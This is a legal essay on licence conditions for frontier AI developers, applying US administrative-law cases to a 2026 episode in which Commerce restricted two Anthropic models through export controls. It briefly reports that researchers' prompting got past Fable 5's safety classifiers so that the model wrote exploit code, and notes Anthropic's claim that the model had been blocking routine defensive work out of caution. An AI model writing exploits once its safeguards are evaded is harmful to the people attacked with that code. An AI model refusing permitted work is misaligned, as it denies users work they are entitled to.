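# Licence conditions for frontier AI developers and their legal basis

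## What a licence condition is and the legal tests it must pass

A licence is an official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Governments license nuclear reactors, aircraft, banks and new medicines. Some researchers have proposed that they also license frontier developers. These are the companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A licence condition is a binding requirement, attached to a licence, on how the holder may carry on the activity. A holder who breaks it faces a penalty, or suspension or loss of the licence.

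Licence conditions matter for AI because they let a regulator require something of one developer that no published rule requires of anyone. A published rule is a binding requirement of general application that an authority makes and publishes by the procedure set in law. The flexibility of conditions is attractive because nobody can write down all the right precautions for AI in advance. It is also what a company is most likely to contest, since it may reasonably ask who authorised the demand, why it applies to that company alone, and how anyone could have known of it beforehand. American courts settled much of the law on these questions decades ago, in disputes over holding companies, union elections and airbags.

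### What a licence adds to a duty, a tax or liability

Suppose a legislature wants developers to find out, before release, whether a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. It could impose a legal duty to run the test. Companies could still start work without permission, so the regulator would have to learn that a company existed, discover that it had skipped the test, and prove it. A tax on untested models would discourage developers from skipping the test, but they could lawfully do so if they paid. Liability would let victims sue after the harm occurred. The prospect of damages might make a developer careful, though less so if the harm would exceed the company's assets or couldn't be traced to a particular model.

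A developer that needs a licence may not begin the licensed activity until it has shown the regulator its evidence and the regulator has agreed. If the evidence is weak, the regulator can refuse without having to prove that anyone broke the law. After granting the licence, the regulator has leverage that a fine does not provide, because it can suspend the permission on which the business depends.

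Under licensing, a slow or mistaken regulator stops useful work that a tax or a liability rule would have left to the company's judgement. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-discussed white paper, considered two ways to secure compliance with safety standards. A supervisory authority could identify and punish breaches, or the government could license the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues worried both about stifling innovation and about moving too slowly for the pace of the technology, and they did not claim to know where the balance lies.

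A government that chooses to license must also decide what needs a licence. It could license developers, so that a company would need a one-time approval before training any model above a set amount of computation, and the regulator would examine the company's security and management. It could license training, so that each large training run would need separate approval before it began. Or it could license release, so that a developer could train a model without a licence but could not offer it to the public until the regulator had seen the test results.

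Whether to license a model's release or its developer depends on where one thinks the danger arises. Anderljung and colleagues named three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, a deployed model is hard to protect against misuse, and models spread quickly. A release licence deals with misuse by the public, but it comes too late if, before release, thieves copy the model from the developer's servers or the model does damage while only the developer's staff are using it. A developer licence comes early enough, but a regulator that has approved a company knows rather little about its next model. This is presumably why Anderljung and colleagues wanted intervention during development, at deployment and afterwards.

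Conditions also differ in how many licensees they bind. A standard condition appears in the same words in every licence of the same type. An example is a requirement to report a serious security breach within 72 hours. The regulator writes a case-specific condition for a single licensee or product. If tests showed that one company's model was unusually good at breaking into computer networks, the regulator might license its release only to named security firms. A standard condition has nearly the same effect as a published rule, so lawyers will ask why the regulator did not make a rule instead. A case-specific condition looks more like a judgment in a dispute and raises questions about evidence and equal treatment.

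### Making a rule and deciding a case

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 divides most of what American agencies do into two processes, rule making and adjudication, and the division determines which procedure an agency must follow. Section 551, in the text of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a "rule" as "an agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. It defines an "order" as an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rule making, "but including licensing". Adjudication is the process that leads to an order.

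The Act defines its licensing terms broadly. A "license" includes a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption "or other form of permission", so an agency cannot avoid the Act by calling its permission something else. "Licensing" includes granting, renewing, denying, suspending or revoking a licence, as well as limiting, amending, modifying or "conditioning" it. A federal agency that writes a condition into a licence is therefore adjudicating, and the result is an order.

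*Administrative Procedure Act*, a legal reference chapter, explains that rulemaking regulates future conduct and is essentially legislative, while adjudication determines present and past rights and liabilities. It concedes that the line between them is not always clear. Licence conditions are hard to classify because they look to the future, as rules do, and because the statutory definition of a rule includes statements of "particular" applicability, which could describe a requirement for a single company. They fall under adjudication because the definition of an order expressly mentions licensing.

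To make a rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a notice in the Federal Register (the government's daily gazette), let the public comment, state the rule's basis and purpose, and publish the result. When it attaches a condition to a licence, it deals mainly with the applicant, so other developers and members of the public who would bear the risk may not learn of the condition until it is settled, if at all. Agencies also issue guidance, which officially states how they read the law or what they expect but does not in itself bind anyone.

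Section 558, as reproduced by the National Archives, allows an agency to impose a sanction, or issue a substantive rule or order, only within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it and "as authorized by law". Section 551 defines "sanction" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include any "requirement, limitation, or other condition affecting the freedom of a person". An agency therefore needs legal authority to impose a licence condition, as well as to fine someone for breaking it.

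Section 558 also protects people who already hold a licence. A holder who applies for renewal in time keeps the old licence until the agency decides. Before an agency begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so, and a chance to show or achieve compliance. The notice requirement does not apply to wilful misconduct or to cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". For frontier models the safety exception could apply in most cases, since an agency that suspended a licence would nearly always be saying that the model was dangerous. The requirement to offer a chance to comply also does not cover amending or conditioning a licence, although Congress included both in its definition of licensing. On the text alone, a developer facing a new condition halfway through a licence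 has less protection under section 558 than one facing revocation, even if the condition would make the licence worthless.

### Five tests

These provisions, and the decisions of the courts on them, yield five questions to put to any licence condition:

1. *Authority.* Did the legislature give the regulator the power to impose it?
2. *Procedure.* Did the regulator use the process that the law prescribes for a decision of that type?
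3. *Fair notice.* Could the licensee have identified the requirement before facing a penalty for breaking it?
4. *Reasons.* Did the regulator explain, from the evidence, why it imposed the condition?
5. *Review.* Can anyone take the decision to a court, and what may the court examine?

The same questions apply to the restrictions that the US government placed on AI models in 2026. Constitutional limits on licensing speech may be a further obstacle to requiring a licence to release a model. British courts ask similar questions in different terms.

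### Authority

The leading recent decision on authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which concerned herring boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service required owners of vessels with certain permits to carry observers on some trips, and to hire the observers themselves if the government did not pay. This duty worked much like a standard licence condition. The Service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could reduce an owner's annual returns by up to 20 per cent. Congress had allowed fishery plans to require observers and had named three groups of vessels that must pay for them, but Atlantic herring boats were not in any of those groups.

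The lower courts upheld the requirement under the doctrine from *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, under which courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide the best reading of a statute independently, even on a technical matter. They may find the agency's view persuasive, particularly where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but they are not bound by it. The Court did not decide who pays for observers, because it had agreed to hear only the *Chevron* question.

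Agencies still have some discretion. The Court accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress delegated a choice to the agency, for instance by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. A statute that allowed an AI regulator to attach "appropriate" safety conditions would therefore give it real discretion, though its extent could be disputed. The fisheries statute allowed plans to include measures "necessary and appropriate" for conservation and management, but the boat owners still had a serious argument that Congress had never let the Service make them bear the cost.

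An agency is least able to rely on general statutory words when it wants to do something very large. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the Clean Power Plan under a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act that allowed it to base emission limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". Part of the plan relied on coal plants burning coal more efficiently, and the rest depended on moving electricity production from coal to gas and renewables. The agency projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent by 2030. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six to three that Congress had not given the agency the power to base emission limits on such a shift.

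This reasoning is known as the major questions doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's (2022) summary of the majority opinion, courts should hesitate when an agency claims a power whose history and breadth, or economic and political significance, are unusual. Congress rarely grants such power in vague or subtle language, so the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization". The majority counted it against the EPA that Congress had several times considered and rejected a similar programme.

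*West Virginia* concerned a published rule, but its reasoning also applies to licences. An agency that claimed the power to license frontier AI under an old statute about commerce or communications would be in the EPA's position. Even under a proper licensing statute, the nature of the condition would matter. A requirement to test a model before release resembles the efficiency measures at coal plants because it makes the licensed activity safer. Using conditions to limit how much computation the whole industry could consume would be closer to reorganising the electricity supply, and the regulator would need clearer authorisation from Congress.

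Bolinder (2026) argues in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that courts must first decide whether an agency had the authority to act, and only then whether it acted sensibly. That order is sound because a regulator can have excellent reasons for a condition it has no power to impose, and a judge who began with the reasons might never notice the lack of power.

### Procedure, and what *Chenery* permits

A dispute over shares settled whether an American regulator may require something of one company when no rule requires it. Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, was reorganising under a 1935 statute and needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its plan. While successive plans were before the SEC, the company's managers bought preferred stock on the open market. Under the fourth plan, those purchases would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new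 common stock. The managers had committed no fraud and concealed nothing, and no rule forbade the purchases. The SEC still refused to approve the plan until it was amended to require the managers to surrender the stock at cost plus accumulated dividends.

In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected this order because the Commission had based it on principles of fairness that it wrongly thought courts already applied to company directors. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result on new grounds, relying on its own experience of reorganisations and the standards in the 1935 statute, which required a plan to be "fair and equitable". The Court upheld the second order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947).

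The managers had argued that the Commission could act against such purchases only by a general rule for the future. The Court answered that an agency sometimes has to decide without one. The agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, it may have too little experience to turn a tentative judgement into a fixed rule, or the problem may be too specialised and variable for a general rule to cover. In such situations the choice between a rule and an individual order lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

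That list seems to fit frontier AI well. Developers find capabilities in their models that they did not predict, no regulator has long experience with these models, and a safeguard that works for one model may do nothing for the next. *Chenery* is also closer to licensing than its subject suggests, because the Commission was deciding whether to grant an approval, and Congress had listed approvals as a type of "license" a year before the Court's judgment.

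The opinion itself sets several limits on this permission. The Court said that agencies should fill gaps in a statute by rules "as much as possible". It also required that the harm from applying a new standard to past conduct be weighed against the harm of a result contrary to the statute. This mattered to the managers because they had already bought their stock. An applicant who sees a condition before starting work has less to complain of, but a developer who spends heavily on training a model and then receives a condition forbidding its release is in the same position as the managers. The Court repeated that judges may uphold an order only on the grounds that the agency gave, and that the agency must state those grounds clearly. The agency's power to make the order still had to come from the 1935 statute, because *Chenery* only lets an agency choose the form in which it uses a power it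 already has.

Some scholars would narrow the decision further. According to Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation*, only four of the seven justices who took part joined the majority opinion. Felix Frankfurter was one of the two dissenters. In Frankfurter (1946), a paper from the month the Court heard the case, he objected that the Commission had decided "a case at large" without connecting its result to any general considerations. Lawson and Postell (2023), who examined the justices' correspondence, concluded that the Court never meant the agency's discretion to be absolute and that later courts overlooked the qualifications. In the published version, Lawson and Postell (2024) propose a strong presumption against agencies making law through individual cases.

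The U.S. Supreme Court has not taken that path in its best-known later decisions. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974), it confirmed that an agency may announce new principles when deciding a case. That case concerned the status of companies' buyers under labour law, and buyers' duties varied so much between firms that a general standard would have been of little use. Even if courts accepted Lawson and Postell's argument, a condition that binds one licensee, under a statute that expressly allows conditions, differs from the lawmaking they object to. Their argument would be stronger against a regulator that used one company's licence to announce what it expected of every company.

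The National Labor Relations Board did roughly this in 1966. In a case called *Excelsior*, it announced that employers would have to hand over the names and addresses of employees entitled to vote in a union election. It did not apply the requirement to the companies in that case, and it delayed the requirement by 30 days for everyone else. The Board had not followed the procedure for making a rule. When it later ordered another employer, Wyman-Gordon, to produce such a list, the company refused, arguing that the order rested on an invalid rule.

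The U.S. Supreme Court enforced the Board's order in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), but no majority agreed on the reasoning. Justice Fortas, writing for four justices, thought that the Board had tried to make a rule in *Excelsior* without following the proper procedure, and that the rule bound nobody. In his view, Wyman-Gordon still had to obey because the Board had ordered it to do so in the company's own case. Justice Black, writing for three justices, thought that *Excelsior* was a legitimate adjudication. He also pointed out that under Fortas's reasoning an agency could ignore the rulemaking procedure and lose nothing, because a direct order would be valid even if it simply repeated an invalid rule.

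Applied to licences, the Fortas opinion means that a condition in one developer's licence binds only that developer. Its competitors would be wise to read the condition as a sign of what is coming, but they have no duty to follow it until the regulator writes it into their licences or makes a rule. Black's objection is just as relevant, because a regulator could put the same condition in every licence it issues and so make what is in effect a rule without public comment. Nothing in *Wyman-Gordon* firmly prevents this, but judges notice it, which discourages regulators from doing it. *Facilitating the Use of Rulemaking by the NLRB* (1991), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, cites an appeals court that thought the Board's refusal to make rules had exposed it to charges of opportunism, and that would have deferred to the Board more if it had made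 some.

### Fair notice

A regulator may be unable to punish a company under a reasonable reading of its rules if it gave no fair warning of that reading. General Electric rinsed old electrical transformers with solvent, which became contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The company distilled the solvent to reuse it and burned what was left. The EPA read its regulations as requiring immediate incineration of the whole mixture, and fined the company $25,000. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington found the agency's reading reasonable, but held that the fine could not stand because the agency had not given the company fair warning of that reading.

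Under the principle of fair notice, nobody should be penalised for breaking a requirement that they could not have identified beforehand. Mintz (2016), in *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity*, complained that courts had rejected too many of the EPA's new regulations on this ground, and added that ambiguous text also weakens the agency's staff well before any trial, when they negotiate settlements.

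Case-specific conditions should do well on this test, because the regulator sends the text to the one company that must comply, and the company can ask what it means. Vague drafting can still cause problems. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the standards for frontier models might need to include the adoption of "state-of-the-art alignment techniques", where alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. This is reasonable advice, but as a licence condition it would be a dynamic reference, a legal standard that points to current knowledge and so changes without new legislation. A developer could fairly ask which techniques count, who decides, and as of what date. A regulator would be safer fining a developer under such a condition if it had first answered these questions in writing.

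### Reasons

The standard for adequate reasons comes from the history of a car-safety requirement. In 1969 the US Department of Transportation first proposed that cars should have passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. It then imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed the requirement in about 60 rulemaking notices. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. Officials had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but by 1981 it was clear that manufacturers would put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and that owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided that the safety benefit no longer justified a cost of around $1 billion, and rescinded the requirement.

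In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a decision by the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. NHTSA doubted that the detachable belts most carmakers planned to install would improve safety. The Court held the decision arbitrary and capricious, the statutory phrase for a decision without adequate reasoning. NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly and had apparently not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for what it does. The Court stressed that this review is narrow and that judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's. NHTSA remained free to reach the same result if it could explain it.

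The justices were unanimous about the airbags, but Justice Rehnquist, joined by three colleagues, dissented in part (Pierce, 2026). He thought a change of administration was a perfectly good reason for an agency to reconsider costs and benefits. Licence conditions for AI would face the same pressure, since governments disagree about the technology and elections replace them. Under *State Farm*, a new administration can still relax a condition, but the agency must explain in writing why the old evidence no longer supports it.

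*State Farm* concerned a general rule, but the test also applies to individual decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court used the same words in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), when it reviewed and upheld orders of the Federal Communications Commission. For a case-specific condition, the regulator must also explain why it chose this licensee. If it restricted one company's model but not a rival's similar model, it would need to point to some difference between them.

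### Review

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets how closely American courts examine such decisions, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained its structure in *Loper Bright*. Judges decide questions of law for themselves, but they set aside policy choices only if these are arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, and findings of fact in formal proceedings only if they lack substantial evidence. If a developer argues that the regulator has no power to require a test, the judge will therefore decide the question afresh, but a developer who argues that the test is a waste of money will probably lose.

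All of that depends on somebody bringing a case, and an important requirement can be introduced without one. In *Excelsior*, the Board announced a new duty but did not apply it to the employers involved, so they had nothing to appeal against. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing in *Wyman-Gordon*, counsel acknowledged that there had been "no opportunity for judicial review" in *Excelsior*, and said that review could come when the Board ordered a later employer to comply. That review came three years after *Excelsior*, and only because Wyman-Gordon refused to comply.

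Licensing makes this problem worse. Many developers will accept a legally doubtful condition so that they can release a model next week, because suing could delay the release until next year, when the model may be obsolete. The regulator can then copy the condition into other licences for years without any judge considering whether it had the power to impose it, and by the time someone objects, the condition looks like settled practice.

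Parties other than the licensee may also be able to challenge a condition. State Farm, an insurance company, sued because the government had dropped a safety requirement, under a statute that expressly allowed review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard. An AI licensing statute could allow equally broad review, or it could limit review to applicants, in which case nobody could contest a condition for being too weak. An agency's promise not to enforce a requirement does not necessarily end a case. In *West Virginia*, the EPA told the U.S. Supreme Court that it did not intend to enforce the Clean Power Plan, but the Court decided the case anyway because the agency had not said that it would refrain from imposing similar limits later.

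### Unwritten safety practice

Unwritten safety practice is what competent operators do for safety even though no law, published rule or licence requires it. A company's testing routine is still unwritten in this sense if the company describes it in a public document or researchers set it out in a paper, as long as nobody has a legal duty to follow it.

When Congress legislated on car safety in 1966, much of the technology for safer cars was undeveloped or untested, as the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *State Farm*. Before officials could make a change compulsory, they had to study whether it worked, what it cost and whether the public would accept it. Such study takes time, and engineers keep learning while it goes on. The people who build a new machine usually meet its hazards first. They try fixes and keep the ones that seem to work, but often they can't yet say which of their habits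 matter. An official who made all of these habits compulsory at that stage would be enforcing some that have no effect on safety.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that frontier developers should avoid large jumps in capability between model generations and should assess risks before training as well as before release. They called such practices "nascent" and in need of further development. A published rule that fixed the 2023 versions of these practices might well be out of date by now, which is the best argument for leaving the details to licence conditions that a regulator can rewrite.

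A regulator cannot fine a developer for failing to follow a good practice that is not written into law, for the same reason that General Electric did not have to pay its $25,000 fine. It can turn the practice into a published rule, if it knows enough to write one, or put it into a particular licence, if statute gives it that power. The two *Chenery* decisions show how a regulator should justify such a licence condition. The Commission lost in 1943 because it claimed to be applying an existing duty when there was none. It won in 1947, with the same result for the same managers, because it presented the requirement as its own judgement under its own statute and gave its reasons. A regulator would repeat the Commission's first mistake if it told a developer that the law already required a rival laboratory's testing routine. It would do better to admit that the requirement is new and explain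 why it is justified.

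## The United States in 2026: restrictions on the release of AI models

No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model. But in June 2026 the US government caused one developer to withdraw two new models for all users worldwide, and persuaded another to limit a launch to a few chosen customers. It relied on a review programme it called voluntary and on export controls, which no administration had previously used to restrict access to a frontier model.

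### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The Director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

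Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait more than 30 days. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

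Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, Adam Conner calls the government's later actions a stark contradiction of this promise. Legally, however, section 3(c) only stops officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power. It does not affect the powers Congress has given them elsewhere, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies anyone an enforceable right under the order, so a developer who believed that the review had become compulsory could not sue on the basis of section 3(c).

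### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

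Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it must obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

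The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy that Bloomberg saw. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Commerce said it feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. That fear had some basis. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so anyone who defeated those safeguards completely would have had Mythos 5. From the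 government's perspective, even a modest bypass within three days of launch was a reason to doubt the whole arrangement.

The administration also blamed Anthropic's conduct, saying the company had failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised its concerns (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls, faced questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in Commerce.

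Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5 was blocking out of caution. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI, which Kessler named as the source of the government's risk assessments, thought highly of the safeguards that Commerce had found inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and the government has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

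### What Anthropic gave in return

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. A second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place. According to Axios, which saw the letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not elaborate. He reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

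On 30 June he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

Neither side has published a full list of terms. The nearest thing to one is Anthropic's post of 30 June, which describes a technical change and four commitments. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and it accepted that the classifier would also interrupt more harmless coding work. It then promised to:

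- give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and assign its own staff to help with the tests
- notify the government promptly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication
- set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing
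- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic says these commitments reflect both existing work and new proposals, but does not say which of them, if any, Commerce demanded. Their legal status is unusual because Commerce imposed a licence requirement and later removed it, but by either side's account never issued a licence to which it could attach conditions. If Anthropic withdrew the promised computing power next year, Commerce could not fine it for breaking a licence condition, but it could send another letter.

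Commerce had already sought something in return for letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain Chinese sales in exchange for licences. In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and Trump set the government's share at 25 per cent. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export-control statute forbids fees for handling a licence application. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States, which allows it to call the payment an import duty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but that none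 had been shipped by then. Anthropic promised safety work rather than a share of its revenue, and that work at least relates to the danger Commerce cited. But free computing power is worth money, and a statute that allowed officials to ask for it would have to specify the amount.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Department of Commerce to control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and an exporter looks up the item and its destination to find out whether it needs a licence.

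BIS can require one company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction, without changing the list, by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. Such transactions were lawful without a licence before the letter, but the company commits an offence if it continues them without one. BIS can send or withdraw a letter within hours.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a broader rule. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia, but they concerned physical goods and a known destination, whereas the letter to Anthropic restricted the use of an online service by every foreign national.

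Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two provisions cited in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Reform Act lets Commerce establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in certain countries will obtain the item.

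### Whether Commerce had the authority

Of the five tests, authority is the hardest for Commerce to meet. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the directive also applied to Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. Commerce could answer that a ban limited to a few countries would achieve little because an intelligence officer can open an account elsewhere under a false name. That might justify a wider control, but it doesn't show that Congress or the regulations allow one.

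The wording of section 4817 fits better, because it covers new technology in general and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is needed as one type of interim control. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. If no such process had identified Anthropic's models, the section gives the directive little support. Kessler told the House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, but he was contrasting letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His answer doesn't explain how the models came to be among the technologies that section 4817 covers.

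Commerce must also show that there was an export. This can happen inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country. The question is whether letting someone use Fable 5 releases any technology to them. A user types a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which, together with its design, make up the working model.

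BIS's past statements favour Anthropic. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the BIS website, under which remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also wrote in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power.

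Commerce's best reply probably concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to it resembles handing over the technology in pieces. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the treatment of ordinary software is a precedent against this argument. With effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program. The regulations nevertheless exclude finished programs from the rule on deemed exports, so a slow and uncertain way of extracting technology has not counted as a release before.

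The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, which the essay also discusses. A single answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. But the letter controlled the models and did not mention particular answers or items.

Commerce had a stronger legal case for applying the directive to Anthropic's foreign staff. A foreign engineer who handles the weights has access to the technology itself, and the essay accepts that this access is probably a release. A court could therefore uphold the directive for a few people inside the company but find it unlawful for nearly everyone else it affected.

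Under *West Virginia*, judges would also consider how new the claimed power was. On 18 June, House members questioned the action in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), calling it a significant new application of export controls to advanced AI. An agency will struggle to show that Congress clearly gave it a power if it told industry for years that it lacked that power and then used it to shut down a major product worldwide. But courts tend to give the executive more room on national security, so the doctrine might carry less weight here than it did against the EPA.

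### Procedure, fair notice and reasons

Section 4821 of the Reform Act exempts export-control functions from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce therefore doesn't have to publish a proposed control and invite comments, or give a licence holder the warning that section 558 would otherwise require before it withdraws a licence. The exemption also removes the ordinary right to challenge agency action in court, along with the arbitrary-and-capricious standard of review that the Supreme Court applied in *State Farm*.

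Congress did this because a public warning that the government is about to restrict a sale would encourage the buyer to hurry. That reason is weaker for a model that millions of people already use, but it still applies, since a hostile user with a few days' notice could query Fable 5 around the clock.

Even without section 4821, *Chenery* would have helped Commerce justify issuing a letter instead of a rule. The problem was new, the government had little experience of it, and waiting had drawbacks. This argument weakens with time. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could publish a temporary control in an existing holding category, 0Y521, once it had worked out which technical features concern it. Other developers could then see the limit before they crossed it.

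The directive does fairly well on fair notice in the narrow sense. Anthropic knew what it had to stop doing, and Commerce did not penalise it for anything it had done before the letter arrived. The company had only ninety minutes to comply, but it did so. Anthropic could not learn from the letter how to regain permission, because Lutnick set no standard for the safeguards to meet. Competitors knew even less, since a company about to launch a similar model could not tell whether a mild bypass would bring a similar letter.

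The letter's reasons would probably not satisfy a court applying *State Farm*. Lutnick cited the legal provisions and the risk from foreign military intelligence but, in Bloomberg's account, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Kessler's explanation came more than a month later, which under *Chenery* is too late to support the order.

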